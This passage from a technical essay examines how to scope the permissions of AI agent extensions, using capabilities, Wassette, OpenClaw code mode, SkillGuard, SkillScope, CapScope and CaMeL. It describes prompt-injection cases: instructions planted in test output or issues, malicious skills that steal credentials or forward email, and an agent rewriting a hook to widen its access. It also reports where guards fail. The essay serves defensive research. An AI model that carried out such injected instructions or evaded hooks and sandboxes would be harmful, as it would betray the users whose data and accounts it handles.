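The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the system folder, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse to touch the billing file, but the folder held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two sources of access, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

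With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, so the compiler would never need to check a file name.

A formatting hook is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the developer's access, and it gets a file name from a tool call that the model wrote. If that name led to a file the agent wasn't allowed to change, the hook would change it anyway.

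### Rebuilding the formatting hook

Suppose the harness replaces the hook with a small isolated component. After each edit, the harness passes the component a capability to read and rewrite the file the agent just changed. The component has no network connection and can't start other programs, and the harness stops it after two seconds. The table compares what the two versions could do if their code were malicious.

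| Target | Hook with the user's full access | Component with one file |
|---|---|---|
| The edited file | Read, change or delete it | Read it or replace its contents |
| The rest of the project | Read, change or delete it | Nothing |
| Login keys, tokens and personal documents | Read, change or delete them | Nothing |
| The network | Send out anything it has read | Nothing |
| Other programs | Start them, or change what they do | Nothing directly |
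| Running time | Ten minutes by default, but it could arrange to start again later | Two seconds after each edit |

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into an agent marketplace. The skills stole login keys for online services, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. A malicious formatter could reach none of these if its access were limited to one source file.

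The component also limits the agent's effective access better than the hook does. In the earlier example of a laptop with ten important resources, the agent reached the last three by rewriting the hook's script. Rewriting the component's code would gain it nothing, because it can already change the file that the component receives. The developer therefore doesn't have to protect the component's code from the agent, though the harness's code for granting access still needs protection. This assumes that the isolation has no serious flaw.

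Formatters often need a settings file as well. The harness can change that file, but it can give the formatter read-only access. Miller and Shapiro treat this as access to a different object, one that can read the file but not write to it. Hegelich and colleagues use a related method in their research system, where access tokens can only lose permissions as agents pass them on.

The harness may also need to revoke a right. Miller and colleagues explain how to do this with a forwarder, a technique that Redell described in 1974. The harness gives the component a forwarder that relays its requests to the file, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. When the two seconds are up, the harness flips the switch. The component still holds its capability, but neither that capability nor any copy given to another program provides access to the file anymore. Revocation can't undo changes that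 the component has already made.

In the kind of system Miller and colleagues favor, a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a capability to reach. The formatter can reach no other program, so it cannot share the file. Ordinary login tokens lack this protection because a token is a string of characters, and any program that can read it and send text somewhere can pass it on.

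### Browsers, Deno and WebAssembly

Several widely used platforms already restrict the code they run, but only some of them use true capabilities. Deno runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser. WebAssembly is a compact program format that many languages can compile to. A WebAssembly component is a program in that format with a typed list of what it needs from outside.

| Platform | How code gets access | What one grant covers | True capabilities? |
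|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extensions | The author declares permissions in a file, and the browser or the user grants them | A browser feature or a set of websites, for the whole extension | No |
| Deno | The user lists permissions when starting the program | A path, a network host or a program to run, for all the code in the process | No |
| WebAssembly components | The program that runs the component supplies each function it imports | One function, or one open file or folder | Yes, if the imports are narrow |

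Declared permissions can still be firm limits. For example, a browser stops an extension from reading a site it has no permission for. These permissions differ from capabilities because the code names a site or a file when it acts, rather than selecting a right, and the platform checks that name against a list.

Chrome's `activeTab` permission gives an extension temporary access to the page in the current tab when the user clicks the extension. The click both selects the page and grants access to it, so the extension doesn't need standing permission for every site.

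Deno could also approximate the rebuilt formatter if the harness started a new Deno process after each edit, with permission to read and write only the edited file. For a program with one job and one file, this is nearly the same as a capability. But a program with permissions for two purposes still has Hardy's problem. A compiler running in Deno with access to both a statistics file and an output file could write to the wrong one if a user supplied the wrong name. Deno's limits also don't apply to other programs that a Deno process starts, so permission to run a shell is close to full access.

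A WebAssembly component can affect things outside its own memory only through its imports. For the formatter, the harness could supply one function that reads the edited file and another that replaces its contents. It could just as easily supply a function that opens any path on the computer. Explicit imports make a component's access easy to see, but someone still has to limit it.

### OpenClaw's code mode

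Some agent products now apply this approach to programs that the model writes. OpenClaw's code mode gives the model two main tools instead of a long list. The model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the other tools as functions, so it can combine several calls in one step.

Each of those calls passes through a narrow interface that carries only plain data, which OpenClaw calls the host bridge. OpenClaw then applies the same sandbox rules, approvals and hooks as it does to an ordinary tool call. QuickJS, one of the two available engines, runs the program inside WebAssembly with no direct access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs. By default, each run can use up to 64 MiB of memory and ten seconds, not counting time spent waiting for an approval.

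QuickJS is no longer the default engine. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Code Mode internals*, it was the only engine, and OpenClaw stated that "model code is hostile". According to OpenClaw's *Code Mode*, the default is now a feature of Node, a common program for running JavaScript, and this feature "is not a security boundary". The bridge remains, but OpenClaw warns that the bridge's checks on tool calls don't contain a program that breaks out of Node. Users who want the isolation QuickJS provides have to select it themselves.

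OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether code mode is on by default. OpenClaw's *Code Mode configuration* and *Code Mode quickstart* both give the default as automatic, which turns code mode on for models that write code-mode programs reliably, including Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The internals page still lists it as experimental and off by default. If the chosen engine can't load, OpenClaw stops the run instead of giving the model direct access to all its tools, which is stricter than what Claude Code does when its sandbox can't start.

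According to OpenClaw, a program isolated with QuickJS still gets the power of any tool the user grants it. The tool functions resemble capabilities, since the program can call only the ones it receives. But a file tool takes a path as text, so OpenClaw's ordinary rules determine which files the program can access.

Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, offers a similar design. Its *How Code Mode works* describes an isolated engine that is separate from the connectors, which supply access to services such as GitHub, and from the part that controls approvals. Codex also has a code mode, but OpenClaw notes that it is a separate implementation.

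### Wassette

Wassette is closer to the rebuilt formatting hook because it runs extension code that other people wrote. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes it as a way for agents to download WebAssembly components and use them as tools over MCP. A component starts with no access to files or the network.

In Microsoft's demonstration, the user loads a component that fetches web pages and asks for a summary of a blog post. The component has no permission to contact the blog's domain, so the agent asks the user to grant it. Once the user agrees, the component fetches the page but still can't contact any other domain.

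Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* gives an example policy in which a component may read and write a workspace folder, read one settings file and contact one host. The user can revoke each permission later.

Microsoft describes Wassette's security as capability-based, and the underlying WebAssembly layer supports that description. The policy looks more like a set of declared permissions, because it lists allowed paths and hosts by name. It also applies to the component rather than to a single call, so a user who wanted Wassette to format whichever file the agent had just edited would have to change the policy after every edit or grant access to the whole project folder. Most people would surely grant the folder. Microsoft's commands for granting permissions cover files, hosts, environment variables and memory but not running time, so the two-second limit would probably have to be set some other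 way.

Wassette is still a young project. As of mid-June, GitPedia's *Wassette* lists version 0.4.0, from February 2026, as the latest release. Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, dates the last code change to June 3. Existing tool servers need rewriting before Wassette can run them, which Microsoft calls the biggest barrier to adoption. *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin* (McDonald, 2025) presents a toolkit that may help with this by letting developers build tool servers as WebAssembly components in several languages.

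### Permissions that become too coarse

A common objection is that narrow permissions don't stay narrow. An extension's author usually has to choose them before anyone knows which files a task will involve, so the surest way to make the extension work is to request access to a whole folder or every website. The Wassette formatter is an example.

Operating systems have had the same problem. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems described a feature also called "capabilities", but these are a fixed set of flags. One flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer. Miller and colleagues argue that no fixed set of flags can support least privilege, because people create and delete files all the time.

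They propose giving a program each access right when it needs it. The harness can identify the file the agent has just edited and grant access to it, so nobody has to predict which file the program will need. This works less well when the files a tool needs depend on what it finds as it runs, as with a formatter that searches parent folders for settings. The harness could find the settings first and pass them in, but somebody would have to write that code for each formatter.

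Hardy reports that his team at first feared capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but the finished systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was describing his own company's product, though. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Agent vendors risk the same result because their extensions have to run on ordinary laptops.

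### People who approve every request

Narrow permissions can also mean more approval prompts, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Wassette asks the user before loading a component and again before the component contacts a new domain. Microsoft says agents sometimes need help with permission errors and suggests telling them "please fix the permission errors", but a user who types this has already decided to grant whatever the agent requests next.

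Smaller grants reduce the harm a careless approval can do. Someone who wrongly lets a component contact one domain hasn't given it their login keys. The harness can also skip many prompts when the user's action already shows what the extension needs. A developer who sets up a formatter has agreed to let it format files, so the harness can pass it each edited file without asking again.

This doesn't help if the extension requests everything at the start and the user agrees. An organization could refuse to install extensions that request broad access, but someone would have to judge which requests are reasonable.

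### Tools that need wide access

Some tools need more than access to one file. A search tool may have to read the whole project, a deployment tool needs a cloud login, and a build tool has to start other programs.

An extension that needs wide access to one kind of resource can still be denied others. A search tool can be allowed to read every file in the project but not to change files or use the network. A backup tool could be split into one component that reads and encrypts files and another that sends the encrypted result to a single host. The component that uses the network would then have no access to the original contents.

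Build tools are harder to restrict because the programs they start may need almost anything a developer's account can reach. Isolating the whole harness is often more practical than listing every permission they need. A team could also combine the two methods by running its build tools in a virtual machine and giving the formatter access to only one file.

### Misuse within a correctly scoped right

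A malicious formatter with access to one file can still put a flaw in that file, and the flaw takes effect when somebody runs the project.

Miller and Shapiro explain this by separating permission from authority. A program's permissions are what it can do directly, while its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. The formatter has permission to change one file, but its authority extends to anything that later runs or trusts that file. That authority may be small if the file is a page of documentation and large if it is a build script.

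The same applies to network access. For example, workspace files could leave Cowork through an approved domain. Permissions on an extension's code also don't restrict a skill's written instructions, because the model follows those using its own tools and access.

Sometimes a narrower right can prevent misuse. Instead of letting the formatter rewrite the file, the harness could have it return a proposed version, then save that version only if it differed from the old one only in layout. Miller and Shapiro call small programs of this kind access abstractions, because they enforce limits that the underlying system can't express. This check would need a reliable parser for each programming language, and no similar check exists for a tool whose job is to change what the code does.

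## Scoped permissions built for agent extensions

Narrow access helps only if somebody can work out what an extension needs. That is easy for a formatter, which needs the file the agent has just edited. It is harder for a skill, because a skill can combine written instructions with scripts, and the access it needs can change with each user request.

Skills also come without a list of what they need that a harness could enforce. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the open standard for skills does not restrict a skill to the tools it declares. A user can run a skill in a sandbox, but nobody can check whether the sandbox is tight enough, because the skill's author doesn't have to state what the skill needs.

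Researchers have built several systems to supply the missing list. They differ mainly in who or what writes it: the skill's author, a program that analyzes the skill, a program that reads the user's request, or an administrator.

### Permissions declared by the author

Each Android app comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it requests. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to skills. A SkillGuard manifest lists kinds of action, such as reading files or sending data to a website, and marks each one as allowed, forbidden or requiring the user's approval. An entry can also set limits, such as allowing file access only inside the project folder.

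When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the manifest's permissions to the session, and a hook checks every tool call against them before the call runs. The permissions appear to belong to the session, so if the agent loads two skills, each may be able to use the permissions the other declared. Shell commands get an extra check because one command can start a script that does many things. A second, read-only agent examines the command and any project scripts it uses to work out which permissions they require.

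The researchers tested 50 skills from a public benchmark in Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code, each running a small model from the tool's own vendor. Every skill had a safe version and versions with malicious instructions. SkillGuard cut the success rate of attacks that blended in with the skill's normal steps from 35.3% to 20.7%, and of blatant attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Completion of legitimate tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole drop came from Codex, where the number of completed tasks fell from 40 to 32 out of 41.

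Just over half of the attacks that had worked before still worked, often because they used permissions the skill already had. One attack forwarded every email in an inbox using the permissions the skill needed to send ordinary mail. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to named domains or addresses.

During the test, the software automatically approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared, so the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on the protection SkillGuard can provide. A user might refuse some suspicious requests, though approval fatigue would probably limit the extra protection.

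The test also favored the defense because two of the researchers wrote the manifests after reading the safe version of each skill. A stranger who publishes a malicious skill would write its manifest too, and could request whatever permissions the attack needs.

Even honest skill authors may get their lists wrong. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,061 marketplace skills with readable settings and found that only 770 listed any pre-approved tools. Of those 770, 59% left out something the skill's files could do. The figures come from a scanner made by Metano Labs, which employs three of the paper's authors.

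However, the list of pre-approved tools only removes prompts, so an author can leave a tool out without breaking the skill. If a harness enforced the list, an incomplete one would stop the skill from working. Authors would then probably request too much access, as developers of phone apps and browser extensions have.

### Permissions inferred from the skill

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what a skill does instead of relying on its author's account. The system maps the actions that the skill's instructions and scripts can lead to, and a language model flags the suspicious ones. The system then writes realistic user requests that would trigger each flagged action and runs the skill twice per request, once as written and once without the action. It treats an action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorize it or the task succeeds without it.

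One of the researchers' examples is a published skill that tracks periods of focused work. The skill only has to read local records to show a graph of the last seven days. Its instructions also include sending the report and details of the computer to an outside Telegram account.

Deleting such an action could break another request that needs it. SkillScope therefore rewrites the skill so that the action runs only under a stated condition, such as when the user has asked to send the report. If the action is inside a script, SkillScope splits the script into parts that the agent can run separately. The rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test, compared with 144 when the researchers removed the actions.

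In a set of 200 hand-labeled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. Those 95 skills produced 472 cases in which a task triggered an over-privileged action, and rewriting the skills reduced this to 54, a drop of 89%. SkillScope missed another 35 cases, and if those remained unchanged, the overall drop would be about 82%. The rewritten skills also worked in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae, where over-privileged actions fell by 86% to 90%.

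But the conditions are written instructions, and the agent's model decides whether a request meets them. In some of the remaining cases, the model missed a condition among the skill's other instructions. SkillScope can therefore improve a skill's default behavior, but it doesn't contain a model that ignores a condition or follows an injected instruction.

### Permissions derived from the user's request

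*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which is built on the open-source coding agent Pi. CapScope takes its limits from the user's request, and the harness enforces them.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call receives only the request and the names of the project's files and folders. The model proposes which files the task needs to read or change and which commands it needs to run. Ordinary code checks this proposal and sets it as the limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task. Nothing the agent reads later can raise the limit, although CapScope can ask the user to approve an extra permission.

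CapScope then divides the permissions among several agents. One agent coordinates the repair, a second runs the tests, a third edits the source code, and a fourth runs the tests again. The agent that runs the tests has no permission to edit source files. If the test output contains a planted instruction to edit a source file, the model may try to follow it, but the harness will block the edit.

CapScope stores each permission as a pair (e, φ). Here e is a kind of action (read, write or run), and φ is a test that accepts or rejects the action's target. An agent can receive a permission (e, φ′) only if the agent delegating the work has a limit that includes some (e, φ) for which

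φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for every target a.

An agent's permission can be narrower than the limit but not broader. For example, if the limit covers the whole `src` folder, an agent can receive permission for `src/parser.py` alone.

The researchers call these permissions capabilities, but in practice they work more like Deno's permissions than like unforgeable references. The model still names files as text, and the harness checks the names against a table.

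The test used five small Python repair tasks, with malicious instructions planted in five kinds of places, such as documentation and test output. The researchers compared CapScope with three other policies and ran each policy 75 times.

| Policy | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
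| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangers, such as access to login keys, but the attacks used ordinary project actions that it allowed. A policy written for the task blocked some of them. Most of the improvement came when each agent had its own permissions, which didn't further reduce the number of completed repairs.

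In two of CapScope's seven failures, the permissions were too narrow for the repair. In another two, the agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the system didn't pass the work to an agent that could make it. The other three runs fixed the tests but then reached the time limit. CapScope was slow partly because the model often kept trying after the harness had blocked an action.

All three successful attacks came through a project file that holds standing instructions. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can succeed when a permission is broader than necessary, or when injected text influences which permissions one agent passes to another.

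CapScope was tested on only five small bugs, with one model and one harness, which is too little to predict how it would handle a large project. It still needs a sandbox, because a permitted test command runs the project's own code, which can do things CapScope never checks. Permitted search commands can also look outside the folders the agent may read.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system that limits how long permissions last by withdrawing them after trusted events, such as the tests passing or the agent finishing part of the task.

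### Permissions attached to data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also controls which data an action may use. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its design. One model writes a short program of tool calls from the user's request, without seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks those labels.

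Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The first model plans the steps before the agent reads the channel, so a malicious message there can't add steps. The message could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. A policy can prevent this by refusing any address that came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel.

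Most published tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

Later results show a larger drop in completed tasks with weaker models. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of legitimate tasks. With the same model, a lighter defense, which marks untrusted text, completed 60% but let many more attacks through.

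Nikolaou and colleagues' results imply that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 without attacks. Both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked 17 tasks, and both failed another 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Better models should write better plans, but they may not help when a policy forbids the only way to complete a task.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that one agent could pass untrusted text to another, which then treated it as a trusted instruction. Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop in completed tasks was modest for the strongest models. The experiments used no policies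 on data, so they measured only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

A fixed plan works badly for some tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in a project's README file. The agent can't plan those steps before reading the file. Debugging is often similar, because each error determines what to try next. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents, not coding agents.

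Researchers have also adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the basic version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Manipulated images still got past the strongest extra checks.

### Products, prototypes and untested proposals

Administrators can already restrict agents in commercial products through features such as Claude Code's managed settings. Zhu and colleagues tested similar built-in controls in six harnesses. Such rules usually don't change with the user's request.

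*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a more flexible approach, in which an employee's role would set the maximum permissions, a classifier would narrow them to the task, and further rules would forbid dangerous combinations. So far, it includes a synthetic dataset of 600 items as a first step toward an evaluation.

Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor describe what each version of a skill can do and sign the description. They haven't built or tested this system.

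| System | Who writes the policy | What receives the permissions | What enforces them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | The skill's author, or two researchers in the test | The session | Hooks | Prototype tested in three widely used products with small models |
| SkillScope | An automated analysis | Each action in the skill | The model, following rewritten instructions | Prototype whose rewritten skills ran in four widely used products |
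| CapScope | A model, with checks by ordinary code | Each agent | A hook in the harness | Small prototype on five repairs in one harness |
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan, and separate policies cover data | Each piece of data | An interpreter | Prototype tested mainly on simulated tasks |
| *Dynamic Capability Scoping* | An administrator and a classifier | The agent, for each task | Not yet built | No test of the full design |
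| Independent skill profiles | A marketplace or assessor | None, since the profile only informs a decision | Nothing | No test |

The attack rates in these studies don't show which system is best, because the attacks, models and tasks all differed. The CapScope study gives the clearest evidence that narrower permissions help, since it changed the policy while keeping the tasks and model the same.

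### When the guard is itself a hook

SkillGuard limits skills, but it is itself an extension. In Claude Code, it runs as a command hook outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Its permission list puts installing a hook in the same "system" class as using the camera or microphone.

This can still be an improvement, because the user can review one guard more easily than every skill. But the guard is only as reliable as the arrangements around it. Bouras and colleagues set out several requirements for CapScope, and Claude Code's documented behavior suggests others. A hook is a reasonable place for the guard if all of these conditions hold:

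- The agent and its skills can't change the hook, its settings or the stored permissions.
- The hook can block an action before it happens. A hook that only records actions is not enough.
- If the hook fails, the harness blocks the action.
- No other extension can override the hook's refusal.
- The harness doesn't start a skill's own hooks or tool servers without a separate check.
- A sandbox limits what permitted commands can do once they are running.

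By default, Claude Code falls short in its sandboxing and its handling of hook failures, and on some personal computers it also lets mods override a hook. An administrator can fix much of this by using managed settings and running the harness inside a larger boundary.

SkillGuard and CapScope check only tool calls, so a malicious skill could have a manifest that lists few permissions and still include a hook that runs with the user's full access. Unless the harness blocks or confines the hook, the manifest describes only part of what the skill can do.

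Vendors could avoid some of these problems by building the permission check into the harness. A simple check needs little more than the tool call and the list of permissions, so it wouldn't need a separate program with access to the user's login keys.

### One skill under four policies

Suppose a skill reads a project's issue tracker, writes a weekly report, and can post the report to a team chat. The user asks only for a report on this week's open issues, saved in the project's `reports` folder. As in the earlier issue-tracker example, a stranger's issue contains an instruction to copy private source code into a public reply.

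In this invented example, the skill's author has declared access to the tracker, the project's files and the network. The administrator has approved the chat service and given the agent a read-only login for the tracker.

| Action | Declared by the author | Inferred from the skill | Derived from the request | Set by the administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issues | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
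| Save the report | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post the report to the chat | Allowed | Only if the user asks | Blocked | Allowed |
| Read the source code | Allowed | No rule | Blocked | Allowed |
| Reply publicly to an issue | Allowed | No rule | Blocked | Blocked |

The author's list is too broad to stop the attack because access to the tracker covers both reading and replying. The email permissions in the SkillGuard test were similarly broad, covering both ordinary messages and mass forwarding. If the author had declared read-only access, the list would block the reply.

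An analysis of the skill would find the chat step and make it depend on the user's request. It would produce no rule about public replies, because the instruction to reply publicly is in a stranger's issue, not the skill. The model might still follow that instruction.

Permissions derived from the request fit this task best. The harness sets them before the agent reads any issues, so the stranger can't give the agent permission to reply. CapScope would have to be extended to support this, because its permissions cover files and commands but not individual actions on an issue tracker. The user might also have to approve another permission if the report needed a document linked from an issue.

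The administrator's read-only login blocks the reply even if every other check fails. A colleague who wants the agent to answer issues would need a separate login, which somebody would have to create and manage.

If the user asked for both a report and a public reply, the agent would need permission to reply. With labels on data, as in CaMeL, a policy could still block any reply containing text that only the project's members may read.

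A team can combine these sources by allowing an action only if each policy permits it. If D is the set of actions the author declared, T the set derived from the request and A the set the administrator permits, the agent may take the actions in

D ∩ T ∩ A.

Here, that leaves reading the issues and saving the report. The team should use the analysis to review the skill beforehand, not as a fourth set, because its conditions depend on the model. When the lists are combined, an action missing from any one of them is blocked. If the list derived from the request left out the `reports` folder, the skill couldn't save its report, even though the author and the administrator had both allowed it.

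The stranger could still put a false claim in the issue, and the agent might repeat it in the report. All four policies allow this, because the user asked the agent to read the issues and write about them.
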